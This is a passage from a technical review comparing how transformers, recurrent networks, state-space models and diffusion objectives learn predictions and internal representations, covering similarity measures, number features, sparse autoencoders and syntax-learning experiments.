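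The standard deviation of the difference between two independent runs is about 1.4 times that of a single run, so these figures imply that it is at most about 0.012 nats. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the overall gap between the Olmo models. The recurrent network's deficit of 0.10 to 0.20 nats on repeated 5-grams is far larger still. The adjusted difference of 0.0035 nats between content words and function words is less certain, because Li and Merrill's intervals reflect variation between texts but not between training runs, and the studies of seeds measured only the average over all tokens.

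Average loss is more stable than many benchmark scores. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) describes models with 1.3 billion weights, trained from eight random seeds on 100 billion tokens each. Accuracy on many benchmarks varied greatly even when only the starting weights changed, while perplexity was relatively stable.

Models trained from different seeds can have similar average losses but make very different predictions. Fehlauer and colleagues found that Pythia models with different seeds agreed less about rare tokens at the end of training than before it began. For tokens in the middle of their ranking, the KL divergence between seeds was about 0.41. This figure isn't comparable with a loss gap of 0.03 nats, because the loss gap uses only the probability of the actual next token and lets positive and negative differences cancel. Li and Merrill did not measure the KL divergence between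 the Olmo models, although the shared tokenizer and public weights would allow it.

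## Whether different architectures form the same internal features

Two models can make the same predictions by different methods. For example, a network can track swapped objects one swap at a time or combine neighbouring swaps in pairs. Two models might also both encode whether a number is even, while only one of them uses that information to predict the next token. So comparing internals can't settle whether two models have the same input-output function. The comparison still matters because many methods for understanding and monitoring language models read the internal vectors directly.

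### What equal predictions imply

Exactly equal predictions do fix one part of the network. A language model typically multiplies its final vector $h$ by a matrix $W$ to get a score for every possible next token, then exponentiates and normalizes the scores to get probabilities. If two models give the same probabilities after every context $c$, their scores can differ only by a constant $a(c)$, which the normalization removes:

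$$W_1 h_1(c) = W_2 h_2(c) + a(c)\,\mathbf{1}$$

A vocabulary has far more tokens than $h$ has entries, so the scores normally determine $h$. If an LSTM and a transformer computed exactly the same function, their final vectors would therefore be the same up to a linear transformation, $h_1(c) = M h_2(c)$, with the same matrix $M$ for every context $c$.

This guarantee does not cover the earlier layers. It is also weak for real models, whose predictions are never exactly equal, because some directions in $h$ may hardly affect the output and can differ freely. Researchers therefore have to measure how similar the internals are, mostly with two measures.

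*Mutual nearest neighbours* compares which inputs two models place close together. For each of $n$ inputs, it finds the $k$ other inputs with the most similar vectors in each model and calculates the fraction that appear in both lists. If the three sentences nearest to one about Paris are about London, Rome and Madrid in one model, and London, Rome and Texas in the other, the overlap is 2/3. Unrelated models would score $k/(n-1)$ on average.

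*Centered kernel alignment* (CKA) uses the strengths of all the similarities as well as their order. With one row per input in the matrices $X$ and $Y$, and each column shifted to an average of zero, it is

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\;\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA equals 1 if one set of vectors is a rotated and rescaled copy of the other.

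### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known claim about convergence between models' internal representations. It argues that as vision and language models grow, they measure the distance between data points in increasingly similar ways, and that all such models are heading towards a shared statistical model of reality. The main test gave vision models 1,024 Wikipedia images and gave language models the captions. The more capable the language model, the more its ten nearest neighbours for each item overlapped with the vision model's.

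The overlap was small. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with one vision model and one language model and got a score of 0.135, which means the models shared an average of 1.35 of their ten nearest neighbours, against about 0.1 by chance. With 15 million candidate neighbours instead of 1,024, the score fell to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models didn't show this drop. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a photo of a car may be the only other car. In a large one, the vision model's nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make. The agreement held up only when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection, so Koepke and colleagues concluded that image and text models share broad categories but differ in the details. They also found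 that the overlap's rise with language ability levels off in recent models.

CKA has a different problem. It can be high for models that have nothing in common. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that its chance level rises with the width of the vectors. For random vectors with $d$ independent entries of equal variance, a short calculation gives a chance level of about $d/(n+d)$, where $n$ is the number of inputs, so the chance level is about 0.5 when $d = n$. Depth inflates the score too, because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs. Larger models can therefore get higher scores even when their features are no more alike.

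Their remedy is to shuffle the pairing of images and captions many times, find the score $\tau$ that shuffled data rarely exceed, and rescale the real score $s$ to

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right)$$

The correction changes a raw score of 0.6 to 0.2 when the threshold is 0.5. It lowered CKA's correlation with the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker hypothesis, that models converge on which inputs are close to each other but not on the distances between them.

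Later work in 2026 disagrees on whether models converge in global structure as well as local structure. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) linked all the inputs into one network, keeping the total length of the links as short as possible, and found that more capable models increasingly agreed on the links. They took this as convergence in global structure, although the trend flattened when they also required the lengths to match. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, replied that about 88% of the links the models shared join an input to its nearest neighbour, so the test largely repeats the local one. They also criticized the correction for CKA. For one family of language models, correcting the best score over all layers changed its correlation with model size from 0.68 to −0.85, but at a fixed layer the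 trend kept its original sign. They consider convergence in global structure an open question.

Others question whether the hypothesis is precise enough to test. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that whether it is true depends on which transformations count as leaving a representation the same. If any linear transformation is allowed, convergence on a small sample is close to trivial, but if only rotations are allowed, models of different widths generally can't converge. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) adds that imperfect measurements weaken CKA, and that correcting for their reliability changes the ranking of models. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) nevertheless calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", while acknowledging that researchers don't agree on what the models converge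 to.

The evidence that models arrange inputs in roughly similar ways is much stronger than the evidence that they share a single representation. But it is of little use for judging the effect of architecture, because the language models that Gröger and colleagues tested came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families, which are all transformers. Comparing them with vision models varies the kind of data, but the question here requires comparing different architectures trained on the same text.

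### Mamba and Pythia on the same text

In *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) compared Pythia and Mamba models with 1.4 billion weights, which share a tokenizer and were both trained on the Pile. They recorded the vectors that pass from layer to layer as the models processed about 500,000 tokens of web text.

In Pythia, a single direction accounts for a disproportionate share of the variation among the vectors, while Mamba's vectors spread much more evenly over the available dimensions. Falcon, another transformer, and its recurrent counterpart FalconMamba differ in the same way. Attention seems to be responsible, because in Jamba2, a hybrid, the dominant direction became stronger after every attention layer and weakened over the Mamba layers that followed.

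This difference has little effect on how much information the vectors hold. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz compressed the vector for a single token to a fixed number of dimensions, put the reconstruction back into the model and measured the KL divergence between its old and new predictions. The same level of compression changed both models' predictions by a similar amount at every layer except Mamba's last, where the effect was larger. They also trained linear probes, restricted to a few dimensions, to read facts such as a person's occupation or a country's capital. The probes needed about the same number of dimensions in both models, and removing the directions with the most variation reduced their performance about equally, so transformers evidently don't store such facts in their dominant direction.

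The models were also much more alike locally. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz rescaled each model's vectors so that all directions had equal variance, which keeps the dominant direction from largely determining the CKA score. After this rescaling, the similarity was low over general text but high among sentences about a single kind of fact. At corresponding depths, each token's ten nearest neighbours among 10,000 tokens were largely the same in both models.

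However, this local agreement appears very early in training. After 5,000 steps, about 4% of the total, Pythia's neighbourhoods already matched those of the finished Mamba about as well as they matched those of the finished Pythia. Models this early in training rely heavily on word frequency and short word sequences, as the Parc models did. Much of the agreement may therefore reflect simple facts such as which word a token is and which words surround it. Two models could share all of this and still differ on the skills that separate architectures, such as copying. The study also did not compare two seeds of Pythia or of Mamba, so it doesn't show how closely two models of the same design would agree.

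### How models represent numbers

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined one feature rather than overall similarity, and found that it can look the same in every architecture but work in only some of them. They studied how language models represent the numbers from 0 to 999. The tokenizer they used gives each of these numbers its own token. A model learns a vector for each token, called an embedding, which is the first thing it computes with when it reads the number.

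Arranged in order from 0 to 999, the embeddings form a long series, and a Fourier transform shows how strongly the series repeats at any given interval:

$$P(\nu) = \frac{1}{N}\left(\Big\|\sum_n \cos(2\pi\nu n)\,e(n)\Big\|^2 + \Big\|\sum_n \sin(2\pi\nu n)\,e(n)\Big\|^2\right)$$

Here $e(n)$ is the embedding of $n$, $N$ is 1,000, and a frequency of $\nu = 1/10$ corresponds to a pattern that repeats every ten numbers. Fu and colleagues found clear spikes at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, including transformers, Mamba models, an xLSTM and Kimi Linear. The spikes also appeared in older word embeddings built from counts of which words occur together.

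Such spikes suggest that the models have learned about even numbers and last digits. To test this, Fu and colleagues trained a transformer, a Gated DeltaNet model, a Mamba-2 model and an LSTM on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. They then trained linear probes to read the remainder of each number after division by 2, 5 or 10 from its embedding. The remainder after division by 10 is the last digit. All four models had the spikes, and the LSTM's were the most prominent, but the probes could read the last digit from every model except the LSTM. Cohen's kappa for the last digit was 0.85 for the transformer (about 87% accuracy), 0.78 for Gated DeltaNet (about 80%) and close to zero for the LSTM.

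### Why a spike is not enough

A one-dimensional example from the paper's proof shows how this can happen. Any number can be written as $n = 10m + r$, where $r$ is the last digit, so 347 has $r = 7$ and $m = 34$. Suppose that its embedding is

$$e(n) = Ar + Bm$$

If $A = 1$ and $B = 0.001$, the embedding of 347 is 7.034, and the embedding of every number ending in 7 lies between 7 and 7.1. Each last digit forms a separate cluster, so a linear probe can tell the ten digits apart perfectly.

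If $A = 1$ and $B = 10$, the embedding of each number is the number itself. The numbers ending in 7 are now spread along the whole line, one in every block of ten. A linear probe for ten classes can only cut the line into at most ten intervals and assign one digit to each. Within an interval, the probe gets only one number right in each complete block of ten, so its accuracy can't exceed 10.9%.

Yet the total power at period 10 is the same in both cases. Fu and colleagues proved that this power depends only on the average embedding for each last digit. These averages are spaced $A$ apart whatever $B$ is, because the $Bm$ part has the same average for every digit. If the power is zero, all ten averages coincide, and a linear probe trained by logistic regression does no better than chance. The probe may still do no better than chance however large the power is, because the power doesn't measure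 how widely the embeddings scatter around their averages.

The theorem concerns the amount of power and not whether a spike stands out from its surroundings. (When the embedding is simply $n$, the neighbouring frequencies are just as strong, so there is no visible spike.) But a visible spike doesn't require much separation either. Let $S_B$ be the variance between the ten averages and $S_W$ the variance of the numbers around their own averages. By the identities in the proof, the mean power at the nine frequencies that belong to period 10 exceeds the mean power elsewhere by a factor of

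$$\frac{N S_B/9}{N S_W/990} = 110\,\frac{S_B}{S_W}$$

Even when the variance between the groups is only a tenth of the variance within them, the spikes are on average 11 times as high as the background. The Fourier transform pools evidence from all 1,000 numbers, whereas a probe classifies each number separately.

With many dimensions, the direction of the scatter matters as well. The best direction $v$ for telling digits apart is the one that maximizes

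$$\frac{v^\top S_B\, v}{v^\top S_W\, v}$$

where $S_B$ and $S_W$ are now matrices that describe the variation in every direction. The LSTM had more power at period 10 than the transformer, but its maximum of this ratio was about a hundred times smaller. Its embeddings vary a great deal for other reasons along the same directions that carry the last digit.

### What produces a readable last digit

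The frequencies of the numbers are enough to produce the spikes. Numbers with certain endings are more common in text, and the spectrum of how often each number occurs has the same spikes as that of the embeddings. The LSTM's spectrum closely resembles this frequency spectrum, so its embeddings may contain little beyond frequency.

A model needs more information from its training text to make a number's last digit readable than to form the spikes. Fu and colleagues retrained the transformer on altered versions of the text, each lacking some of the clues to what a number means, and the spikes still appeared every time.

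| Change to the training text | Kappa for the last digit |
|---|---|
| None | 0.85 |
| At most 8 numbers visible at once | 0.77 |
| Text cut into pieces of 64 tokens | 0.72 |
| Only one number visible at a time | 0.45 |
| Text cut into pieces of 2 tokens | 0.41 |
| Sequences of numbers exchanged between texts | 0.29 |
| Every number replaced by a random one | about 0 |

The last change preserved only how often each number appeared overall. When Fu and colleagues later trained the model from that text on addition, it was also slower to learn to add long numbers, though it may have lacked other useful knowledge of numbers too.

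The choice of optimizer mattered about as much as the choice among the three modern architectures. Fu and colleagues compared AdamW, long the standard, with Muon, a newer optimizer for the weight matrices inside a network.

| Architecture | Muon | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | not tested | about 0 |

The transformer ranks first with Muon and Mamba-2 ranks first with AdamW, so someone who tested only one optimizer could have credited either architecture with the better representation of numbers. Fu and colleagues trained the LSTM only with AdamW, so the fair comparison for it is the AdamW column, where the gap is still very large.

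Recurrence can't be the reason for the LSTM's failure, because Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 are recurrent too. A likelier cause is the lack of residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output so that information and training signals can pass through many layers unchanged. The modern architectures all have them. When Fu and colleagues added them to the 12-layer LSTM, the kappa rose from chance to 0.85 for even and odd numbers and to 0.39 for the last digit. This leaves part of the gap unexplained. The LSTM also had only 101 million weights outside its embeddings, against 185 to 189 million in the other models, and nobody has tested a larger one. (A version with four layers failed in the same way, but it would have been smaller still.)

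These results concern embeddings, which are the same in every context. An LSTM might still compute a number's last digit in a later layer, and a transformer might not use the last digit that a probe can read from its embeddings. So the experiment shows that the architectures formed different features from identical text, but not how much their predictions about numbers differ.

Fu and colleagues also trained transformers only on addition, and the same architecture sometimes formed different features. With numbers of up to nine digits, the tokenizer splits each number into groups of three digits. Each group of the answer is then a sum modulo 1,000, plus any carry, so the model has to learn remainders. Probes for periods of 2, 5 and 10 were nearly perfect with both optimizers. With sums of at most 999, every number is a single token and nothing in the data requires remainders. The features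 then varied with the optimizer and the seed, and the probes stayed near chance. With AdamW, the model trained from one seed learned to add pairs of numbers it had not seen in training, but the model trained from the other seed never did. Models seem to form the same features when the task requires them, which fits the earlier argument that models can differ wherever the training data don't determine the answer.

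### Comparing features with sparse autoencoders

Fu and colleagues knew which feature they were looking for. A sparse autoencoder searches for features without being told what they are. Individual units in a language model usually respond to several unrelated things, probably because the model represents more concepts than it has units. The autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites each internal vector $x$ as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary:

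$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training makes the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ while penalizing the sum of the entries of $f$, which pushes most of them to zero. Each entry of $f$ is a feature, ideally active only for something a person can name, such as a date or the start of a quotation. To compare two models, researchers run both on the same text and check which features are active on the same tokens.

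*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to a Pythia model with 160 million weights and a Mamba model with 130 million. Wang and colleagues matched each feature in one model with the most strongly correlated feature in the other, and found that the two architectures had broadly similar features. Taking the best match among thousands of candidates raises the scores somewhat by chance, for the same reason that searching over many layers inflates CKA.

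In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) compared a Mamba model of 130 million weights with a Pythia model of 70 million on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. They reported that 99.98% of Mamba's features align strongly with a feature in Pythia. They counted a pair of features as aligned if its Jaccard similarity was above 0.35. Jaccard similarity is the number of tokens on which both features are active divided by the number on which at least one is.

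That threshold is not demanding. If two features are active equally often and share a fraction $o$ of their active tokens, their Jaccard similarity is $J = o/(2-o)$, so

$$o = \frac{2J}{1+J}$$

A score of 0.35 means that each feature is active on only 52% of the tokens where the other is active. The best match in the study scored 0.412, or 58%, so none of Mamba's 12,288 features had a nearly identical counterpart.

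The narrow range of scores is also odd. All but three of Mamba's features had a best match between 0.35 and 0.412. Two competent models should share at least a few features almost exactly, such as one for a common word, and have others with no good match. The features may not have been sparse. If a Pythia feature is active on every token, its Jaccard similarity with any Mamba feature equals the share of tokens on which the Mamba feature is active. Mamba features that were each active on 35% to 41% of tokens would then produce the reported scores without any shared meaning. Two unrelated features that are each active on 52% of tokens would also score 0.35. For features active on 1% of tokens, the chance score is only 0.005, so 0.35 would be a real but moderate match. The paper doesn't report how often the features were active, so we can't tell which case applies.

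Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge that they derived the threshold from the observed scores and had no baseline of random pairs. The 99.98% figure therefore adds almost nothing to the evidence for shared features. The paper's main example of a difference is also weak. One Mamba feature responded to web addresses, hyphens in school grades and times in tables, while the closest Pythia feature responded only to the times. Nagaraj and colleagues suggest that Mamba's limited state forces it to merge such patterns. But they used a dictionary of 12,288 features for Mamba and one of 32,768 for Pythia, and a smaller dictionary can cause merging by itself.

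A better test would use dictionaries of equal size and include two models of each architecture, trained from different random seeds, to compare the match between Mamba and Pythia with the match between two Pythia models.

### Recurrent networks and transformers on artificial tasks

Some experiments on artificial tasks do include seed baselines. *Cross-Architecture CKA*, as it is called for short here, is one of them.

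The full paper, *Cross-Architecture CKA Reveals Where Sequence Models Converge and Diverge*, appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. It compares small transformers, LSTMs and GRUs (a simplified relative of the LSTM) on five tasks involving modular arithmetic, formal languages and recall, with eight seeds per architecture.

The two recurrent networks, the LSTM and the GRU, were consistently more similar to each other than to the transformer. On a task with nested brackets, a convergence index was 0.90 between the LSTM and the GRU but only 0.55 to 0.68 between either of them and the transformer. The transformers also did much worse on the tasks under the training settings used, so some of the difference may come from how well the networks had learned the tasks rather than from their architecture.

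The study also found moderate CKA scores between architectures when all of them performed near chance. Networks that haven't learned a task can't share a solution to it, so the similarity must come from something else, such as the structure of the inputs or the same crude guess. A CKA score therefore means little unless the researchers also report how well the networks perform.

Another approach is to work out in advance which internal features a good predictor should have. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) generated text from five parallel hidden processes, each with a three-dimensional state. Every token combines the outputs of all five, and nothing in the token reveals that it has parts. To predict the next token, a network has to keep track of what the text so far implies about the hidden states. It could do this with one large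 table for all combinations, which takes $3^5 - 1 = 242$ dimensions. Since the processes are independent, it could also track each one separately with two numbers, using 10 dimensions in total and losing no information.

The transformers learned the compact form. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in their internal vectors, and the five processes occupied nearly separate sets of directions. Transformers wide enough to hold the large table did the same. Shai and colleagues then replaced some tokens with random ones, which makes the compact form lose information. The transformers still learned it within a few hundred training steps and only later used more dimensions to improve their predictions. The loss alone can't explain why they learned the compact form first, because that form has a higher loss than the alternative.

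Classical recurrent networks and LSTMs partly reproduced these results. A linear map could recover the states of all five processes from every network tested, and the variation always looked more like the compact form than the large table. Narrow recurrent networks closely matched the transformers, with 10 dimensions accounting for 95% of the variation. The variation spread over more dimensions in wider recurrent networks, and this began at smaller widths in LSTMs. The architectures therefore learned the same information about the hidden processes but arranged it somewhat differently, much as Pythia and Mamba do on real text.

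### Whether interpretability tools carry over

Most tools for examining language models come from work on transformers. A tool can carry over to a recurrent model in two senses. The method may work when applied afresh to the recurrent model, or a finished tool, such as a probe trained on a transformer's vectors, may work on that model unchanged.

Many methods for studying transformers also work on recurrent networks. Linear probes could read last digits from Gated DeltaNet and facts from Mamba, and sparse autoencoders run on Mamba's vectors too. Wang and colleagues also mention studies that applied activation patching to Mamba. This method copies an internal vector from one run of the model into another and checks how the output changes. It tests whether the model uses a piece of information, not only whether the information is present. In 2024, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose tried several transformer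 tools on Mamba and RWKV, including one that steers a model's output by adding a vector to its internal state, and found that most of them worked.

Tools that display attention weights are an exception because they can't be used on a purely recurrent model, which has no attention layers. Mabrok and Zafari (2025), in *Controllability Analysis of State Space-Based Language Model*, tested the influence score as a substitute for these tools on Mamba. It works backwards through the text and adds up how much each token can affect all later outputs through the state the model carries forward. Mamba's influence scores were highest for recent tokens and in the middle and later layers.

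Mabrok and Zafari compared three Mamba models, and only one gave content words more influence than function words. Another of the three has the same architecture and the same number of weights, 2.8 billion, but was trained on different text. The training text therefore explains the difference better than size does, although Mabrok and Zafari describe the ability as one that emerges with scale. The two models also show that a feature of this kind can vary within a single architecture.

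The lack of explicit attention weights is also less of an obstacle for some recurrent networks, because they have implicit ones. The output of a simple linear RNN is a weighted sum over earlier tokens, as the formula in the first section showed, and Wang and colleagues cite work from 2024 that derived similar implicit attention weights for Mamba. An LSTM has no such formula, because its update is not linear in the state.

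There is much less evidence that tools built for one architecture work on another without adjustment. Nagaraj and colleagues expect transformer tools to work on Mamba "with high fidelity", but they base this on the 99.98% figure and did not test it. The study by Ben-Artzy and Schwartz suggests why a probe might fail. Pythia and Mamba place the same tokens near each other, but their vectors vary along different directions, so there is no reason to expect a direction that means "capital city" in one model to mean the same in the other. A researcher would first have to fit a map between the two sets of vectors and check how well it works for the particular feature the tool is supposed to detect.

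## Keeping the architecture and changing the training objective

If different architectures learn similar functions because they share a training objective, then training one architecture on the same data with two different objectives should produce different functions. However, two objectives can have the same best solution. Suppose one model is trained to predict every token of a question and its answer, while another is trained to predict only the tokens of the answer. The extra terms in the first model's loss concern the question, so the best possible predictions for the answer are the same for both. Such objectives can lead to different functions only where the data don't determine the best prediction, or where training stops before reaching the minimum.

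### The question-formation test

English speakers turn many statements into questions by moving an auxiliary verb to the front, so "My walrus does move" becomes "Does my walrus move?" Two rules fit this example. The word-order rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence, and the structural rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause. The rules produce different questions from "My walrus who doesn't sing does move". The structural rule gives "Does my walrus who doesn't sing move?", while the word-order rule gives "Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?"

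McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, used this disagreement to compare recurrent networks. All the questions in their training data fitted both rules. Statements like the one about the singing walrus appeared only in a second task, copying statements unchanged. After training, the networks had to turn such statements into questions, and the first word they wrote showed which rule they followed.

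Each model had one recurrent network to read the statement and another to write the output. Some also had attention, which selected parts of the statement either by location or by content. The table gives the median share, over 100 seeds, of questions that began with the structurally correct auxiliary.

| Recurrent unit | No attention | Attention by location | Attention by content |
|---|---|---|---|
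| Simple RNN | failed the ordinary test | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| GRU | 0.01 | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| LSTM | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

With attention by location, the GRU (the LSTM's simpler relative) usually followed the structural rule and the LSTM almost never did, although engineers often treat the two as interchangeable. One likely reason is that a GRU keeps the numbers in its state between −1 and 1, while an LSTM's memory can grow without limit, which makes counting positions easier. When McCoy and colleagues limited the LSTM's memory in the same way, its score rose from 0.05 to 0.43. Removing the limit from the GRU lowered its score from 0.78 to 0.54. Scores also varied with the random seed, from 0.17 to 0.90 for simple RNNs with attention by content.

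None of these networks had a general preference for rules based on sentence structure. In another task, which was to put sentences like "my zebra by the yaks swam" into the present tense, all of them tended to make the verb agree with the nearest noun ("swim") instead of the subject ("swims"). Only a network built around the correct parse tree of each sentence followed the structural rule on both tasks. McCoy and colleagues concluded that learning syntax as people do may require an architecture with syntax built in.

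### Five objectives on the same sentences

Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, noticed that the studies with negative results had all used a loss that counts only the output. They trained small transformers from scratch with five objectives:

- Language modelling is next-token prediction over the whole sequence, including both the statement and the question.
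- Prefix language modelling uses the same network, but the loss counts only the question.
- Sequence-to-sequence training also counts only the question, and uses separate networks for reading and writing.
- Classification asks only which auxiliary should come first.
- Cloze completion hides the places where an auxiliary could stand and asks the network to fill them in.

They tested these objectives on English and German question formation, passive sentences, changes of tense and a simple agreement task. Two of the objectives did not suit every task. Nearly all the models scored close to 100% on new sentences of the kinds they had trained on. Only language modelling consistently led to the structural rule on all five tasks. On English questions and changes of tense, though, it averaged about 75% over five seeds, with some seeds reaching 100%.

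Language modelling and prefix language modelling differ only in whether the loss counts the statement, so they give the cleanest comparison. Ahuja and colleagues varied the depth, width and number of attention heads to see whether the other objectives could match language modelling on English questions. A 12-layer model with the prefix objective came closest, averaging 60% with perfect scores for three of its five seeds. Classification, cloze completion and sequence-to-sequence training never came as close. On German questions and passive sentences, prefix models matched language modelling in some settings. With so few seeds, language modelling and the prefix objective may differ less than the main results suggest.

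Ahuja and colleagues then trained a two-layer GRU, a type of recurrent network, on English questions. Like the transformer, it learned the structural rule with language modelling but not with sequence-to-sequence training. McCoy and colleagues' networks may therefore have failed to learn the rule partly because of their training objective.

### Why the objective might favour structure

Ahuja and colleagues explain the result by asking which grammar describes the training sentences most simply. They compared grammars using Bayes' rule, with a prior that favors grammars with fewer categories and rules. They measured a grammar's fit to the data by the probability it assigns to the training sentences. For the agreement task, they wrote one grammar that follows sentence structure and one that follows word order. The table gives natural logarithms for training data with 120 sentence types.

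| Grammar | Prior | Fit to the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | −367 | −639 | −1,006 |
| Word order | −619 | −616 | −1,235 |

The word-order grammar fits the data slightly better but needs 63 rules instead of 38, so the structural grammar is much better overall. With only 12 types of sentence, a crude grammar that lets any kind of word follow any other is better than both. Transformers trained on those 12 types showed no preference between structure and word order, as the theory predicts.

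This is only a correlation across two datasets, and it does not directly explain why other objectives fail. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that structure helps when a network has to predict every word. A network trained only on the output can copy most of its words from the statement, so grammar helps it less than it helps a network that must also predict the statement without anything to copy from.

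If this is right, the statements in the training data should matter as much as the objective. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) tested this in *Sometimes I am a Tree* by training transformers with language modelling from 50 seeds. When the copying task contained no statements with a clause between the subject and its verb, all 50 models failed to learn the structural rule. When it contained only such statements, the models strongly favoured that rule. In both cases, every model scored 100% on ordinary test sentences. With some mixtures of statements, different seeds learned opposite rules, and other runs kept switching between the two during training. Next-token prediction therefore does not by itself determine which function a model learns, even within a single architecture.

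The same network can also contain both the structural rule and the word-order rule. Ahuja and colleagues took a transformer partway through training, when it followed the structural rule on 30% of the test questions. They then switched off selected attention heads without changing any weights. Switching off one set of heads raised that figure to 100%, and switching off another lowered it to 0%. Adding 10,000 training examples that fit only the structural rule prevented the word-order version from forming.

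### One objective on three architectures

*Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (DuSell and Cotterell, 2025) varied the architecture and kept language modelling as the objective. It compared transformers, simple RNNs and LSTMs, each with about 200,000 weights. The table shows averages over five seeds. "Ordinary" is the probability of writing the whole output correctly on familiar kinds of sentence. "Structural" is the probability, when the two rules disagree, of choosing the right first word, or the right verb form in the tense task.

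| Task | Measure | Transformer | Simple RNN | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English questions | Ordinary | 0.999 | 0.465 | 0.003 |
| | Structural | 0.645 | 0.659 | 0.497 |
| German questions | Ordinary | 0.996 | 0.324 | 0.234 |
| | Structural | 0.868 | 0.845 | 0.992 |
| Change of tense | Ordinary | 0.998 | 0.508 | 0.010 |
| | Structural | 0.145 | 0.039 | 0.036 |

On the structural measure, the three architectures' scores mostly rise and fall together from task to task. This suggests that the architectures respond similarly to the data, but the evidence is weak because the recurrent networks had not learned the tasks. DuSell and Cotterell think that the recurrent networks' fixed-size state kept them from copying the statement accurately. The LSTM scored 0.497 on English questions, so it was probably guessing between the two auxiliaries.

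The transformer's low score on the tense task also seems to conflict with the 75% that Ahuja and colleagues found. Their transformers trained for a fixed 24 passes through the data, and usually learned the structural rule long after they had mastered the ordinary sentences. DuSell and Cotterell stopped training soon after the loss on held-out data levelled off, and used a slightly different version of the task. The function a network learns can therefore depend on how long training continues after the loss has levelled off.

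A model can get the first word of a question right and the rest wrong. Where the rules disagree, DuSell and Cotterell's standard transformer assigned the fully correct English question a probability of only 0.5%. A transformer with an added stack, a memory suited to nested structure, assigned it 32% with the same objective and data. Architecture can therefore have a large effect on this test.

Of these studies, only Ahuja and colleagues' varied both the architecture and the objective. On English questions, the rule a model learned depended on the objective, not on whether the model was a GRU or a transformer. This may not hold for other architectures, since McCoy and colleagues' GRUs and LSTMs differed greatly under a single objective.

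### Predicting tokens in a different order

The grammar experiments use tiny vocabularies and artificial sentences. Masked diffusion offers a test on ordinary text. For each training text, the procedure picks a ratio $r$ between 0 and 1 at random and hides each token with probability $r$. The network then predicts the hidden tokens from the visible ones on both sides. To write new text, the model starts with every token hidden and fills them in over several steps. The training loss for a text is

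$$L = \mathbb{E}_{r}\left[\frac{1}{r}\sum_{i\ \text{hidden}} -\ln p(x_i \mid \text{visible tokens})\right]$$

where the average also covers the random choice of which tokens to hide. The factor $1/r$ makes this equal to the average loss from predicting the tokens one at a time in a random order. The true distribution gives a text the same total probability in any order. For two words $a$ and $b$, for instance, $p(a)\,p(b \mid a) = p(b)\,p(a \mid b)$. Masked diffusion and next-token prediction therefore have the same lowest possible loss, and a diffusion model that reached it would also make the correct left-to-right predictions. In practice the two kinds of model differ because data and training are limited.

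When every token is new to the model, next-token prediction needs much less compute than masked diffusion. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that masked diffusion needs about 16 times as much compute to reach the same loss, or 14 times with a less noisy version of the training loss. As compute grew, the loss of both methods fell at a similar rate, so the factor stayed roughly constant, unlike the widening gap between LSTMs and transformers. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports a substantially smaller gap.

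The ranking can reverse when data are scarce. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 100 transformers with each objective on the same web text, using the same settings. The networks differed only in that the diffusion models could attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. With 100 million unique tokens of training data, the best next-token model had a loss of 3.71 after 50 passes through the data, and further passes made it worse. The best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 passes and was still improving.

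The diffusion model also scored higher on most benchmarks. When trained on 500 million different tokens, it scored 79.1% on a set of science questions, compared with 67.8% for the next-token model. On predicting the last word of a passage, it scored 22.3%, compared with 15.1%. The two were about equal on a test of physical common sense, and the next-token model was slightly ahead on a test of cause and effect. The compute that diffusion needs to match the next-token model grows with the amount of data to the power of 2.17, so ten times as much data requires about 150 times as much compute.

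### Whether the diffusion advantage comes from the objective

Prabhudesai and colleagues attribute the diffusion models' advantage to the variety of their prediction problems. A next-token model trains on the same problems in every pass over the data, while random masking creates new ones. Training next-token models on 16 different orderings of each text brought their loss close to that of diffusion models. Hiding some of the input tokens while keeping the usual order did not help.

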